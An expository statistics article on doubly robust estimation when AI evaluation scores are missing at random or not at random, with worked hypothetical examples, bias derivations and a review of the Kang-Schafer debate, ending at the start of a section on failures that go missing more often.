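# Doubly robust estimation with data missing not at random, and what it can protect in AI evaluation scores

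## Missing scores and the assumptions behind them

Analysts have a missing data problem when they want to know something about a whole collection of cases, usually an average, but some of the values are absent. This happens in surveys when people skip questions, in medical trials when patients drop out, and in evaluations of AI systems when an attempt at a task crashes, times out or ends in an answer that no grader can read. Doubly robust estimation is a standard remedy. It combines a model that predicts the missing values with a model of which values go missing, and in large samples it gives the right average if either model is correct. This guarantee requires a condition on why the values are missing. Statisticians call data that break the condition "missing not at random", and evaluation scores can easily break it.

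In a hypothetical evaluation, an AI agent attempts 1,000 tasks, half of them easy and half hard. The evaluators have scores for 635 attempts and report the average of those scores.

| Tasks | Attempts | Attempts with a score | Successes among these | Success rate among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 340 | 240 | 70.6% |
| Hard | 500 | 295 | 120 | 40.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 635 | 360 | 56.7% |

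The headline score of 56.7% excludes the other 365 attempts. Published benchmarks treat missing scores differently. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, drops refusals and unreadable outputs from its main analysis. *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and lost outputs as wrong, so that a model cannot raise its apparent accuracy by abstaining on difficult items. The agent above would score 56.7% under the *GYROval* rule and 36.0% under the *JMed48k* rule.

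### Notation

A *run* is one attempt by an AI system at one evaluation task. Its *transcript* is the record, complete or cut short, of the prompts, outputs, tool calls and their results. The *score* Y is the outcome of interest, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The *observation indicator* R is 1 if the evaluators have the score and 0 if it is missing. The *covariates* X are whatever the evaluators recorded for every run, scored or not, such as task type and difficulty. The *target* is E[Y], the mean score over all 1,000 runs. The *complete-case mean* is the average over the 635 scored runs, and it estimates E[Y | R = 1] rather than E[Y].

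All this assumes that a run with no recorded score still has one in principle. That seems harmless when a log file is lost, but when the model refuses or the run times out, the assumption is a decision about what the evaluation measures.

*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set-up for human ratings of AI answers. Y is the rating a user gives, R is whether the user gave one, and the covariates describe the user and the conversation.

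The target splits into a part the evaluators can see and a part they cannot:

$$E[Y] = P(R=1)\,E[Y \mid R=1] + P(R=0)\,E[Y \mid R=0]$$

In the example, this is 0.635 × 0.567 + 0.365 × (unknown). Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, point out that the average of the observed values estimates the mean of the observed cases under almost any conditions, but that no estimator does the same for the missing cases. They construct an artificial population in which half the cases respond. The mean is 200 for responders, 220 for nonresponders and 210 overall. The gap between responders and the whole population is a quarter of a standard deviation, which they do not regard as severe, but it is enough to ruin confidence intervals built on the observed average.

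### Three kinds of missingness

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. Three terms grew out of that paper and spread partly through a later textbook by Little and Rubin. One of them, "missing completely at random", does not appear in the 1976 paper, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* The definitions are short for a single score with complete covariates.

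Scores are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if the chance of having a score is the same for every run:

$$P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1)$$

When a server outage deletes whichever runs were on the machine, their scores are close to missing completely at random. The surviving runs are then a random sample of all runs, so the complete-case mean is noisier than it would be with no missing runs, but not biased.

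Scores are *missing at random* (MAR) if the chance may vary with the covariates but, once those are fixed, does not vary with the score:

$$P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$$

Suppose that hard tasks produce long transcripts and graders run out of time for some of them, regardless of how the runs ended. Hard tasks then get scores less often, so the complete-case mean gives too much weight to easy tasks. Among hard tasks, successes and failures are equally likely to get a score. The name "missing at random" misleads people because the missingness depends systematically on task difficulty.

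Scores are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the chance that a score is missing still depends on Y with X held fixed. For example, an agent that is failing a task may repeat the same steps until the time limit ends the run without a score, while an agent that is making progress finishes. Two equally difficult tasks then have different chances of receiving a score because the attempts went differently.

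Whether scores are MAR depends on which variables the evaluators recorded. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines MAR and MNAR relative to a stated set of variables. If graders skip hard tasks and difficulty is in X, the scores are MAR. If nobody recorded difficulty, the same grading process makes them MNAR, because models fail hard tasks more often and graders leave those tasks unscored more often. The paper also shows that adding a fully recorded variable to the analysis can break MAR where it would otherwise have held, so using every recorded variable is not always safe.

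Statisticians have confused two versions of the MAR condition. Rubin's original condition concerned only the pattern of gaps that occurred. A stronger version covers every pattern that could have occurred; Seaman and colleagues call it "everywhere MAR", and Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, call it "missing always at random". A data set with no gaps always meets Rubin's condition, but it can fail the stronger one, because it might have had gaps that depended on the missing values. Claims about how an estimator behaves over repeated samples, including the claim that it is *consistent* (that it converges to the true target as the number of runs grows), need the stronger version, so "MAR" means that version from here on.

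MAR is attractive because Rubin proved that an analyst using likelihood-based or Bayesian methods can leave the missingness process out of the model if the data are MAR and the parameters of that process are distinct from the parameters of interest. Much evaluation work relies on something like this result, though often the assumption is unstated. For example, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) estimates model ability and question difficulty from a large grid of right and wrong answers by minimising a loss over the observed entries, with no term for why the others are missing.

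Evaluators can rule out MCAR if they find that R depends on the covariates X, since both are recorded for every run. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, checked whether its interface failures and unreadable answers depended on features such as the model, the subject area and the difficulty, and concluded that the gaps were not MCAR. No comparable check exists for MAR, because it would require comparing the scores of scored and unscored runs at the same X, and the unscored runs have no scores to compare. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes Rubin's condition as untestable for this reason.

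So the case for MAR has to rest on knowledge of why the data are missing. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) thinks that case is rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passive observation. He sees a consensus for MAR only in the ideal randomised experiment, where a random draw decides which outcomes stay unseen. Kang and Schafer are milder, granting that MAR is unrealistic in many applications but keeping it as a starting benchmark.

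### Predicting the missing scores, or reweighting the observed ones

Under MAR, runs with the same covariates have the same expected score whether or not anyone scored them:

$$E[Y \mid X, R=0] = E[Y \mid X, R=1]$$

The scored easy runs are therefore representative of the unscored easy runs, and the same is true of the hard runs. Analysts can use this in two ways.

*Outcome regression* predicts. The analyst fits an *outcome model* m̂(X), which gives the expected score for each value of the covariates, using only the scored runs. The analyst then applies it to all n runs and averages the predictions:

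$$\hat\mu_{OR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m(X_i)$$

In the example, the model consists of two numbers, 70.6% for easy tasks and 40.7% for hard ones. Half the tasks are easy, so the estimate is 55.6%, about one percentage point below the complete-case mean.

*Inverse probability weighting* leaves the observed scores as they are and counts some of them more heavily. The analyst fits a *propensity model* π̂(X), the probability that a run with covariates X gets a score, and divides each observed score by it:

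$$\hat\mu_{IPW} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R_i Y_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}$$

Hard runs had a 59% chance of being scored, so each hard success counts as 1/0.59, or about 1.69 successes. The extra 0.69 accounts for successes among the hard runs that weren't scored. Easy runs had a 68% chance, so each easy success counts as 1.47. The weighted total is 556 successes in 1,000 runs, again 55.6%. Kang and Schafer trace the method to Horvitz and Thompson, who proposed it in 1952 for surveys. Survey designers know the sampling probabilities because they choose them, but evaluators whose runs crash have to estimate the probability that a run is scored.

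Both methods assume MAR. Outcome regression also needs a correct model of what makes a run succeed (the outcome model), while weighting needs a correct model of why scores go missing (the propensity model). Neither needs the other's model. They agree exactly in the example because X has only two values, so each model is a small table of averages with no functional form to get wrong. With a dozen covariates, the analyst has to choose a functional form, and a wrong choice can bias the two methods differently.

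Kang and Schafer compared how the two methods perform when their models are wrong. They simulated 1,000 samples from their artificial population, which has a true mean of 210, and gave the analyst distorted versions of the covariates, so that the natural models looked fine on the usual diagnostics but were wrong. With 1,000 cases per sample, outcome regression had a root-mean-square error of 1.17 under the correct model and 1.72 under the wrong one. For weighting (in a version that divides by the sum of the weights, which usually makes it more stable), the error rose from 1.81 to 12.10. With 200 cases per sample, weighting's error under the wrong model was only 8.35, so collecting more data made the estimate less accurate. This happened because a few cases had tiny estimated probabilities and therefore enormous weights. Outcome regression has to extrapolate when the unscored runs look very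 different from the scored ones, a weakness this simulation did not test much.

Both corrections also need *positivity*, the condition that every kind of run has some chance of getting a score:

$$P(R=1 \mid X) > 0 \quad \text{for every value of } X \text{ that occurs}$$

If every task that involves a web browser crashes the grading software, no browser run has a score to weight up, and an outcome model has to predict browser scores from other kinds of tasks. A 1% chance of being scored technically meets the condition that every run has some chance, but each such score then carries a weight of 100, and the average depends heavily on a few runs. Weighting theory therefore usually assumes that the probabilities stay above some fixed positive number.

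### Identification and estimation

An analyst can hope to fix a wrong functional form with a more flexible model and more runs, but neither will help if the target is not identified. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes statistical inference, which is about how to learn from data, from identification, which is about what there is to learn. A target is *identified* if the assumptions, together with unlimited data of the kind the evaluators collect, would determine a single value for it. Estimation means getting close to that value with the data at hand.

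Here are two accounts of the agent in the table:

- At each level of difficulty, the unscored runs succeed exactly as often as the scored ones. The true mean is 55.6%.
- The agent succeeds on 60% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and evaluators get a score for 80% of successes but only 50% of failures. The true mean is 45%.

Both accounts reproduce every number in the table. In the 45% account, for example, the agent succeeds on 300 easy tasks and fails on 200. Of these, 240 successes and 100 failures get scores, for a total of 340 scored easy tasks. If the evaluators had run a million tasks instead of a thousand, they would know the table's percentages almost perfectly, but both accounts would still fit. They can choose between the accounts only by making an assumption, and assuming MAR gives 55.6%.

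Manski uses missing outcomes as his basic example of an identification problem for the same reason. A larger sample contains more observed outcomes, but also more missing ones. He credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with making the formal distinction in 1949. Koopmans supposed that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution of the observations and asked what would remain unknown.

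Agreement between methods does not show that MAR holds either. Mathur and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, all estimators that assume MAR and impose no further restriction that conflicts with it converge to the same limit, whether or not MAR is true. If the agent's real success rate is 45%, outcome regression and weighting will both converge to 55.6%, so checking one against the other will not reveal the error. *MIRROR* is a published case where such a check would be too reassuring. Its headline result is a percentage reduction in a failure measure between two test conditions, in data where interface failures left 28% of one experiment's outputs missing. The reduction is 72.9% both among complete cases and after inverse probability weighting, but 55.5% when the missing outputs are counted as incorrect.

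A doubly robust estimator combines the outcome model and the propensity model, so its estimate can still be correct if one of them is wrong. But both models condition only on X, and the two accounts of the agent differ in how R depends on Y once X is fixed. What can double robustness still protect when scores are missing because of how the runs went? What would evaluators have to record, plan or assume to recover the protection it loses?

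## How the doubly robust estimator works

Outcome regression averages predicted scores, so any systematic error in the predictions goes straight into the estimate. The doubly robust estimator uses the scored runs to measure that error and remove it. Every run contributes its predicted score. A run with an actual score also contributes its prediction error, divided by the estimated probability that such a run gets a score:

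$$\hat\mu_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(X_i) + \frac{R_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\right]$$

Suppose the outcome model predicts a 40% chance of success on hard tasks, and 45% of hard runs get a score. An unscored hard run contributes 0.4. A scored success contributes 0.4 + 0.6/0.45 = 1.73, and a scored failure contributes 0.4 − 0.4/0.45 = −0.49. The last two values are impossible as scores, but only the average over all runs matters. As in inverse probability weighting, each scored hard run represents about 2.2 hard runs, so its prediction error is multiplied by about 2.2.

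Rearranging the terms for a single run gives

$$\frac{R\,Y}{\hat\pi(X)} - \left(\frac{R}{\hat\pi(X)}-1\right)\hat m(X)$$

The doubly robust estimator is the weighting estimator plus a correction from the predictions, so statisticians also call it augmented inverse probability weighting. The correction averages to zero if the propensity model is correct. The estimator is also equal to outcome regression plus a correction from the weights.

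Much of the literature on this estimator is about treatment effects. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, points out that the mathematics is the same as for missing data, because the average outcome if everyone took a drug is the mean of a variable that is missing for everyone who did not take it.

### Why one correct model is enough

Write m(X) = E[Y | X] for the true expected score and π(X) = P(R = 1 | X) for the true probability of a score. As the number of runs grows, the fitted models settle on some functions m\* and π\*, which may be right or wrong. Provided π\* stays above some positive number, the estimator converges to

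$$E\left[m^*(X) + \frac{R\,(Y-m^*(X))}{\pi^*(X)}\right]$$

Now take the runs that share one value of X and average the correction over them. Under MAR, R and Y are unrelated once X is fixed, so the average factors:

$$E\left[\frac{R\,(Y-m^*(X))}{\pi^*(X)}\,\middle|\,X\right] = \frac{\pi(X)}{\pi^*(X)}\,\big(m(X)-m^*(X)\big)$$

If the outcome model is correct, then m\* = m and the prediction errors have mean zero given X. They therefore average to zero under any weights that depend only on X, so the right-hand side is zero whatever π\* is. The estimator then converges to E[m(X)], which equals E[Y].

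Suppose instead that the propensity model is correct, so that π\* = π. The ratio is then 1, and the average correction is m(X) − m\*(X). Adding this to m\*(X) gives m(X), so the estimator again converges to E[Y]. This holds even if the predictions are badly wrong, because the correction uses the reweighted scored runs to estimate and remove the predictions' average error.

Under MAR, the mean score of all runs with covariates X equals the mean score of the scored runs with covariates X. Both proofs depend on this equality, because m(X) stands for both means. Without MAR the two means can differ, and neither proof is valid.

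### Case A: a worked example under MAR

A new hypothetical agent attempts 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. It succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, so the true mean is 0.600. Graders score 82% of easy runs and 45% of hard runs, regardless of whether the runs succeeded.

| Tasks | Runs | Scored runs | Successes among scored | Success rate among scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
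| Easy | 500 | 410 | 328 | 0.800 |
| Hard | 500 | 225 | 90 | 0.400 |
| All | 1,000 | 635 | 418 | 0.658 |

The complete-case mean is 0.658, nearly six percentage points too high, because easy tasks make up 65% of the scored runs but only half of all runs.

In the first case, the outcome model is correct, predicting 0.8 for easy tasks and 0.4 for hard ones, but the propensity model wrongly ignores difficulty and gives every run a 0.635 chance of being scored. The outcome model's predictions average 0.600. Its prediction errors sum to 328 − 410 × 0.8 = 0 on scored easy runs and 90 − 225 × 0.4 = 0 on scored hard runs. Dividing these sums by 0.635 still gives zero, so the estimate remains 0.600.

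The next example pairs a wrong outcome model, which predicts 0.658 for every run, with a correct propensity model (0.82 for easy runs and 0.45 for hard runs). The outcome model's errors sum to +58.1 on the scored easy runs, because its predictions for easy tasks are too low, and to −58.1 on the scored hard runs. Dividing by the propensities turns these sums into +70.9 and −129.1. They total −58.3, or −0.058 per run, and adding this correction to the average prediction gives an estimate of 0.658 − 0.058 = 0.600.

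When the outcome model and the propensity model are both constant, the errors of +58.1 and −58.1 get the same weight and cancel, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.658. The usual 95% confidence interval, 0.621 to 0.695, excludes the true value, so the standard error does not show how far off the estimate is.

| Outcome model (easy, hard) | Propensity model (easy, hard) | Outcome regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
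|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 (correct) | 0.635, 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.658 | 0.600 |
| 0.658, 0.658 | 0.82, 0.45 (correct) | 0.658 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.658, 0.658 | 0.635, 0.635 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| 0.85, 0.45 | 0.87, 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.557 | 0.604 |

In the last row, both models are wrong by only 0.05 everywhere. The outcome regression estimate is off by 0.050 and the weighting estimate by 0.043, while the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.004.

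### The bias is a product of two errors

Subtracting the truth from the limit in the proof gives the bias when neither model need be correct:

$$\text{bias} = E\left[\frac{\big(\pi^*(X)-\pi(X)\big)\big(m^*(X)-m(X)\big)}{\pi^*(X)}\right]$$

The bias is zero if either error is zero for every kind of run. If both errors are small, the bias is the product of two small numbers. In the last row of the table, it is 0.05 × 0.05 / 0.87 for easy tasks and 0.05 × 0.05 / 0.50 for hard ones, which average 0.004. The two constant models do badly because their errors are large and in the same direction. Both models treat easy and hard tasks alike, so the outcome model underestimates scores on the same tasks for which the propensity model underestimates the chance of having a score.

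The bias is at most the product of the two models' root-mean-square errors, divided by the smallest estimated propensity. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this bound for data that come in correlated clusters, such as many questions from one user. Standard errors then have to be calculated with the cluster as the unit, and the same would apply to repeated attempts at one task.

The product of the two models' errors matters most when analysts replace simple regressions with machine learning, because the errors of flexible methods shrink slowly as data grows. A model's typical error might shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at 10,000 runs, while the random noise in an average shrinks like n^(−1/2), which is 0.01. The bias of outcome regression is about as large as the model's error, so it could be ten times the noise. As Kennedy describes it, plugging in predictions makes estimating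 one number about as hard as estimating an entire regression function. In the doubly robust estimator, two errors of 0.1 multiply to 0.01. If both models improve at least slightly faster than n^(−1/4), the bias eventually becomes negligible beside the noise, and the ordinary confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is valid.

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes the same property in terms of a derivative. If the two models move slightly away from the truth in any direction, the average of the doubly robust formula does not change to first order. A formula with this property is called *Neyman orthogonal*. The plain weighting formula lacks it, and the paper advises against combining that formula with generic machine learning.

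A valid confidence interval requires more than double robustness. The estimate is consistent if either model is correct, but the argument based on the product of the models' errors applies only when both models converge to the truth. Kennedy considers a case where the propensity model does so but the outcome model converges to something wrong. The estimate still converges. If the propensity model is a simple parametric one, its error behaves like extra sampling noise, which a suitable standard error can include. If it is a flexible learner, the estimate generally converges more slowly than n^(−1/2), and the usual interval is too narrow.

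### Cross-fitting

Flexible models create another problem when the analyst uses the same runs to fit them and to compute the correction. In an extreme case, the outcome model memorises every scored run. Its errors on those runs are then all zero, so the correction is zero too, and the estimate is just outcome regression with an overfitted model. Milder overfitting shrinks the errors, which makes the correction too small.

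Theorists once dealt with this by restricting how complex the models could be, but Kennedy notes that the restrictions may exclude common methods such as random forests and the lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to zero). *Cross-fitting* avoids the restriction:

1. Split the runs at random into K groups, say five.
2. Leave out one group and fit both models on the other four.
3. Use those models to compute the doubly robust contribution of each run in the group left out.
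4. Repeat for each group, then average the contributions of all n runs.

Every run still counts in the final average, but the models used to assess a run are fitted without it. Attempts at the same task should stay in the same group, since otherwise the models would be fitted on near-copies of the runs they are used to assess. The split is random, so a different split gives a slightly different answer. Sample splitting goes back nearly half a century in this literature. Its combination with orthogonal formulas is now called double or debiased machine learning. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it for average treatment effects.

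How much this helps in practice depends on whether the models' errors shrink fast enough as the sample grows, and Ahrens and colleagues are cautious about that. The lasso reaches the n^(−1/4) benchmark if only a few covariates matter, and comparable results exist for neural networks and random forests under strong conditions. Many of those results do not cover the software's default settings, and no known method reaches the benchmark when the true function has many inputs and no simplifying structure. They also reanalyse a study of pay on an online labour market, with covariates that include the text of job advertisements, and find that different reasonable choices of learning algorithm lead to substantively different conclusions. An evaluator who feeds whole task descriptions into the two models should expect similar sensitivity and at least try several algorithms.

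### From survey sampling to "two chances"

Survey statisticians used the formula first. Kang and Schafer trace it to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who in 1976 used weighted errors to correct regression predictions. When survey statisticians knew the sampling probabilities, only the regression could be wrong, so they called the property robustness rather than double robustness.

Biostatisticians reached the formula by starting from weighting. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao proposed augmented weighting estimators in 1994 for regression with missing data. In 1999 Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins showed that such an estimator stays consistent if either model is correct. They also found that it can be computed by adding 1/π̂(X) to the outcome model as an extra covariate, refitting, and averaging the predictions. Refitting makes the weighted prediction errors sum to zero, so no separate correction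 is needed.

Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, extended this version to data collected over time and argued for using it routinely. Statisticians had long disputed whether to model the outcome or the missingness, and with this estimator they did not have to choose. Bang and Robins granted that every model is wrong in practice, but reasoned that the bias will be small if either model is nearly correct, which gives the analyst "two chances" at a nearly correct answer.

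In simulated samples of 500 with a true mean of 1, outcome regression had an average bias of −0.36 when the outcome model was false, and weighting had an average bias of −0.31 when the propensity model was false. The doubly robust estimator's bias was −0.02 when only the outcome model was false, 0.00 when only the propensity model was false, and −0.32 when both were, about as bad as weighting with a false propensity model.

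Bang and Robins also suggested comparing the three estimates to check the models. If the doubly robust estimate differs from the weighting estimate by more than chance allows, the propensity model is suspect. A similar gap from the outcome regression estimate casts doubt on the outcome model. They acknowledged that wrong models can pass this check, though they thought this might be uncommon. In Case A, an analyst who leaves task difficulty out of both models gets 0.658 from all three estimators, so the check misses the error. This mistake is easy to make because analysts usually build both models from the same list of covariates.

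### Two slightly wrong models

Kang and Schafer designed the simulation with distorted covariates, described earlier, with the "two chances" argument in mind. Both of the analyst's models were wrong, but not by much, which seemed to be exactly the case the method was designed for. In one sample of 200, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance, and each wrong model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the corresponding correct model.

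The doubly robust estimator did well when either model was correct. In samples of 1,000, its root-mean-square error was 1.49 with only the propensity model wrong and 1.75 with only the outcome model wrong. With both wrong, its average bias was −21.03 and its root-mean-square error was 157.21. Outcome regression using the same wrong outcome model had an average bias of −0.84 and a root-mean-square error of 1.72. A few extreme samples account for most of this gap, but the doubly robust estimator's median error was also worse, at 5.32 compared with 1.15 for outcome regression.

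Kang and Schafer also tried other doubly robust estimators. One, which fits the outcome regression with weights of 1/π̂(X) and averages its predictions, had an error of 3.33. Another, which adds indicators for five bands of the estimated propensity to the outcome model, had an error of 2.10. The version Bang and Robins recommended, with 1/π̂(X) as a covariate, had an error of about 230,000. None had a smaller error than plain outcome regression. They concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one," at least in some settings.

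*Statistical Science* first published the article in 2007 with several comments. In one of them, *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) reran the simulation and traced the doubly robust estimator's failure to a few enormous weights. In one sample, a case with a true weight of 38.7 received an estimated weight of 17,068, and the doubly robust estimate was −2,213, although the population mean is 210. Robins and Wang had warned in 2000 that doubly robust estimators can perform poorly when weights vary this much. Robins and colleagues thought outcome regression had done well by luck, because the wrong regression line extrapolated well to the cases with missing outcomes.

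To show this, they kept the same population but swapped which cases were observed and which were missing. The table gives root-mean-square errors from their two experiments, with both models wrong and 1,000 cases per sample.

| Estimator | Original simulation | Observed and missing swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Weighting (normalised) | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Doubly robust, standard formula | 83.9 | 3.4 |
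| Doubly robust, weighted regression | 3.3 | 3.1 |

After the swap, outcome regression did worse than every doubly robust estimator they tried. In the rerun, the standard formula's error was 84, compared with Kang and Schafer's 157. Both figures depend on whether one or two extreme samples appear among a thousand, so neither reliably measures typical performance.

Robins and colleagues suggested that the example might be cherry-picked. Kang and Schafer (2007) denied this in *Rejoinder*, saying they had modelled the simulation on a study of dieting among adolescents and had expected it to show the benefits of using two models. They also disputed that the wrong regression was nearly right. Its predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the ends, and these errors roughly cancelled. In the swapped version the errors no longer cancelled, but a plot of them against the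 estimated propensity clearly showed the problem. When Kang and Schafer added a flexible function of the propensity to the outcome model, its root-mean-square error fell from 5.2 to 2.8, lower than that of any doubly robust estimator in the comment. They also pointed out that Bang and Robins had recommended routine use without repeating the earlier warning.

The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. Kang and Schafer did not recommend outcome regression as a default, and they thought that analysts with many missing values should always model the propensity. Robins and colleagues agreed that no estimator is sure to work when the weights vary wildly. They advised analysts then either not to estimate the mean or to fit many versions of both models and report how the estimate changes. If one propensity model is correct, all doubly robust estimates that use it should agree up to noise,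 whichever outcome model they use. An evaluator can refit the models without new runs.

### When some runs almost never get a score

The formula for the bias has π\*(X) in the denominator, so an error that would be harmless at a propensity of 0.5 does fifty times the damage at 0.01. Small propensities also hurt when both models are exactly right. In large samples the variance of the doubly robust estimate is then

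$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}\big(m(X)\big) + E\left[\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)}{\pi(X)}\right]\right)$$

In Case A this gives a standard error of 0.020, compared with 0.015 if every run had a score. If graders scored only 1% of the hard runs instead of 45%, the standard error would be 0.110, and the 95% interval would be 43 percentage points wide. No choice of models would help, because only about five hard runs would have scores.

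A single *estimated* propensity near zero can badly distort the result. Suppose the propensity model gives one scored run a 0.001 probability of being scored, and the outcome model predicts 0.5 for it. The prediction error of plus or minus 0.5 then gets a weight of 1,000. In an evaluation of 1,000 runs, this moves the average by 50 percentage points, up if the run succeeded and down if it failed.

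The estimate can even fall outside the range of possible values. One of the simulated samples in Robins and colleagues' work had a case with an estimated propensity below 1/17,000. If the outcome had been 0 or 1, simple weighting could have produced a mean above 17, which is a success rate of more than 1,700%. The standard doubly robust formula has no upper limit either. Dividing the correction by the sum of the weights instead of by n keeps the result within a factor of two of the possible range. Two other methods always keep it inside the range. One adjusts the propensities until the estimator is a weighted average of observed scores, and the other builds the correction into an outcome model whose predictions always lie between 0 and 1. Robins and colleagues show that no exactly unbiased estimator can guarantee a possible value, so these methods have some bias in small samples. The researchers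 consider that bias worth accepting when the weights are highly variable.

Kang and Schafer advise against discarding the runs with the largest weights, because those runs most closely resemble the unscored ones and provide the best evidence about them. They prefer an idea from Tsiatis and Davidian's *Comment* (2007), in the same issue, which is to apply the weighted correction where the propensity is moderate and rely on the regression predictions where it is small. This limits the damage from extreme weights, but the estimate for the rarely scored runs then depends on the outcome model alone.

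The size of the smallest propensities also explains much of the disagreement between published simulations. In Bang and Robins's first published example, the estimated propensities fall between about 0.25 and 0.5 in large samples. Kang and Schafer describe a clinical trial analysis in which the smallest estimates were 0.14 and 0.07, and a doubly robust method did slightly better than a standard imputation method. Their own simulation has estimates close to zero. An evaluator can look at the distribution of π̂(X) before computing anything else, and it is a good indication of which of these situations applies.

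### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is a recent method for combining many cheap machine predictions with a few expensive labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, review the variants that have appeared since. In an AI evaluation, an automated grader might rate every run while people grade a random subset. For a mean, a common version averages the machine predictions over all n runs and adds the average prediction error on the n₁ runs with a true score:

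$$\hat\mu_{PPI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat m(X_i) + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)$$

This is the doubly robust estimator with a constant propensity. Set π̂(X) = n₁/n for every run, and the correction becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)}{n_1/n} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)$$

The original version averages the predictions over only the unlabelled runs, which does not change the bias if the labels are missing completely at random.

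Prediction-powered inference is valid even when the predictions are poor, provided the labelled runs are a random sample of all runs. This is an example of double robustness with a correct propensity model, since a constant propensity is correct under random sampling. The prediction model must also be trained on separate data, for the same reason as in cross-fitting. Song and colleagues show with house-price data that reusing the training data for inference makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

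Bad predictions cannot bias the estimate under random sampling, but they can make it noisier. With a fraction π of runs labelled, the original version has a smaller variance than the plain average of the labelled scores only if

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(Y,\hat m(X)\big) > \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat m(X)\big)}{2(1-\pi)}$$

An automated grader fails this test if its ratings vary widely but correlate only weakly with the true scores. The evaluators would then do better to ignore them. Later variants scale the predictions down to avoid this problem.

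If the labels are not a random sample, the constant propensity is wrong and the estimate's accuracy depends entirely on the predictions. In Case A, a predictor that uses the true success rates on easy and hard tasks gives an estimate of 0.600. A predictor that assigns every run the same value gives 0.658, whatever that value is, because the correction moves the estimate back to the complete-case mean. When labels are missing at random, weighting each error by an estimated propensity restores the full doubly robust formula. Song and colleagues find that every version they test is biased when labels are missing not at random, as is the plain average of the labelled cases.

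## Why the guarantee fails when missingness depends on the score

Both proofs of double robustness fail when scores are missing not at random, because scored and unscored runs with the same covariates can then have different mean scores. The mean score of scored runs with covariates X is m₁(X) = E[Y | X, R = 1], and the mean score that unscored runs with covariates X would have had if scored is m₀(X) = E[Y | X, R = 0].

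An outcome model fitted on scored runs can only learn m₁. Suppose it learns m₁ perfectly, and the propensity model learns π(X) = P(R = 1 | X) perfectly. The prediction errors on scored runs then average to zero at every value of X, so the correction vanishes and the estimator converges to

$$E\big[m_1(X)\big] = E\big[E[Y \mid X, R=1]\big]$$

The true mean at a given X is a mixture, π(X) m₁(X) + (1 − π(X)) m₀(X). Subtracting it gives the bias:

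$$\text{bias} = E\Big[\big(1-\pi(X)\big)\big(m_1(X)-m_0(X)\big)\Big]$$

The bias is the share of runs without a score times the gap in mean score between scored and unscored runs, computed at each value of the covariates and then averaged. If 20% of runs have no score, and scored runs succeed 30 percentage points more often than comparable unscored ones, the estimate is 6 percentage points too high. For scores between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1, so the bias is at most the share of runs without a score. If a score has no upper limit, such as the cost of a run, the bias has none either.

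The formula depends only on means, so some departures from MAR are harmless. If graders tend to lose both the very best and the very worst results on a continuous scale, observed and missing runs may have the same mean score. A positive gap on some tasks can also offset a negative gap on others. But when scores are only 0 or 1, any dependence of R on Y at a fixed X creates a gap at that X.

Real models are imperfect, and their errors add a second term. If the fitted models settle on m\* and π\*, the total is

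$$\text{bias} = E\Big[(1-\pi)(m_1-m_0)\Big] + E\left[\frac{(\pi^*-\pi)(m^*-m_1)}{\pi^*}\right]$$

where every function is evaluated at X. The second term is the product of errors from the MAR case, with m₁ in place of m. It disappears if either model is right about the runs that evaluators can see, and better learning algorithms or more data shrink it. Neither has any effect on the first term. The estimator is still doubly robust, but for E[m₁(X)], which is the mean score only if the first term is zero.

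*On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2015) describes the standard estimators as a special case in which the log odds ratio between the score and its missingness is set to zero. The paper's own estimators model that odds ratio, which requires extra information.

### Case B: the same agent with failures missing more often

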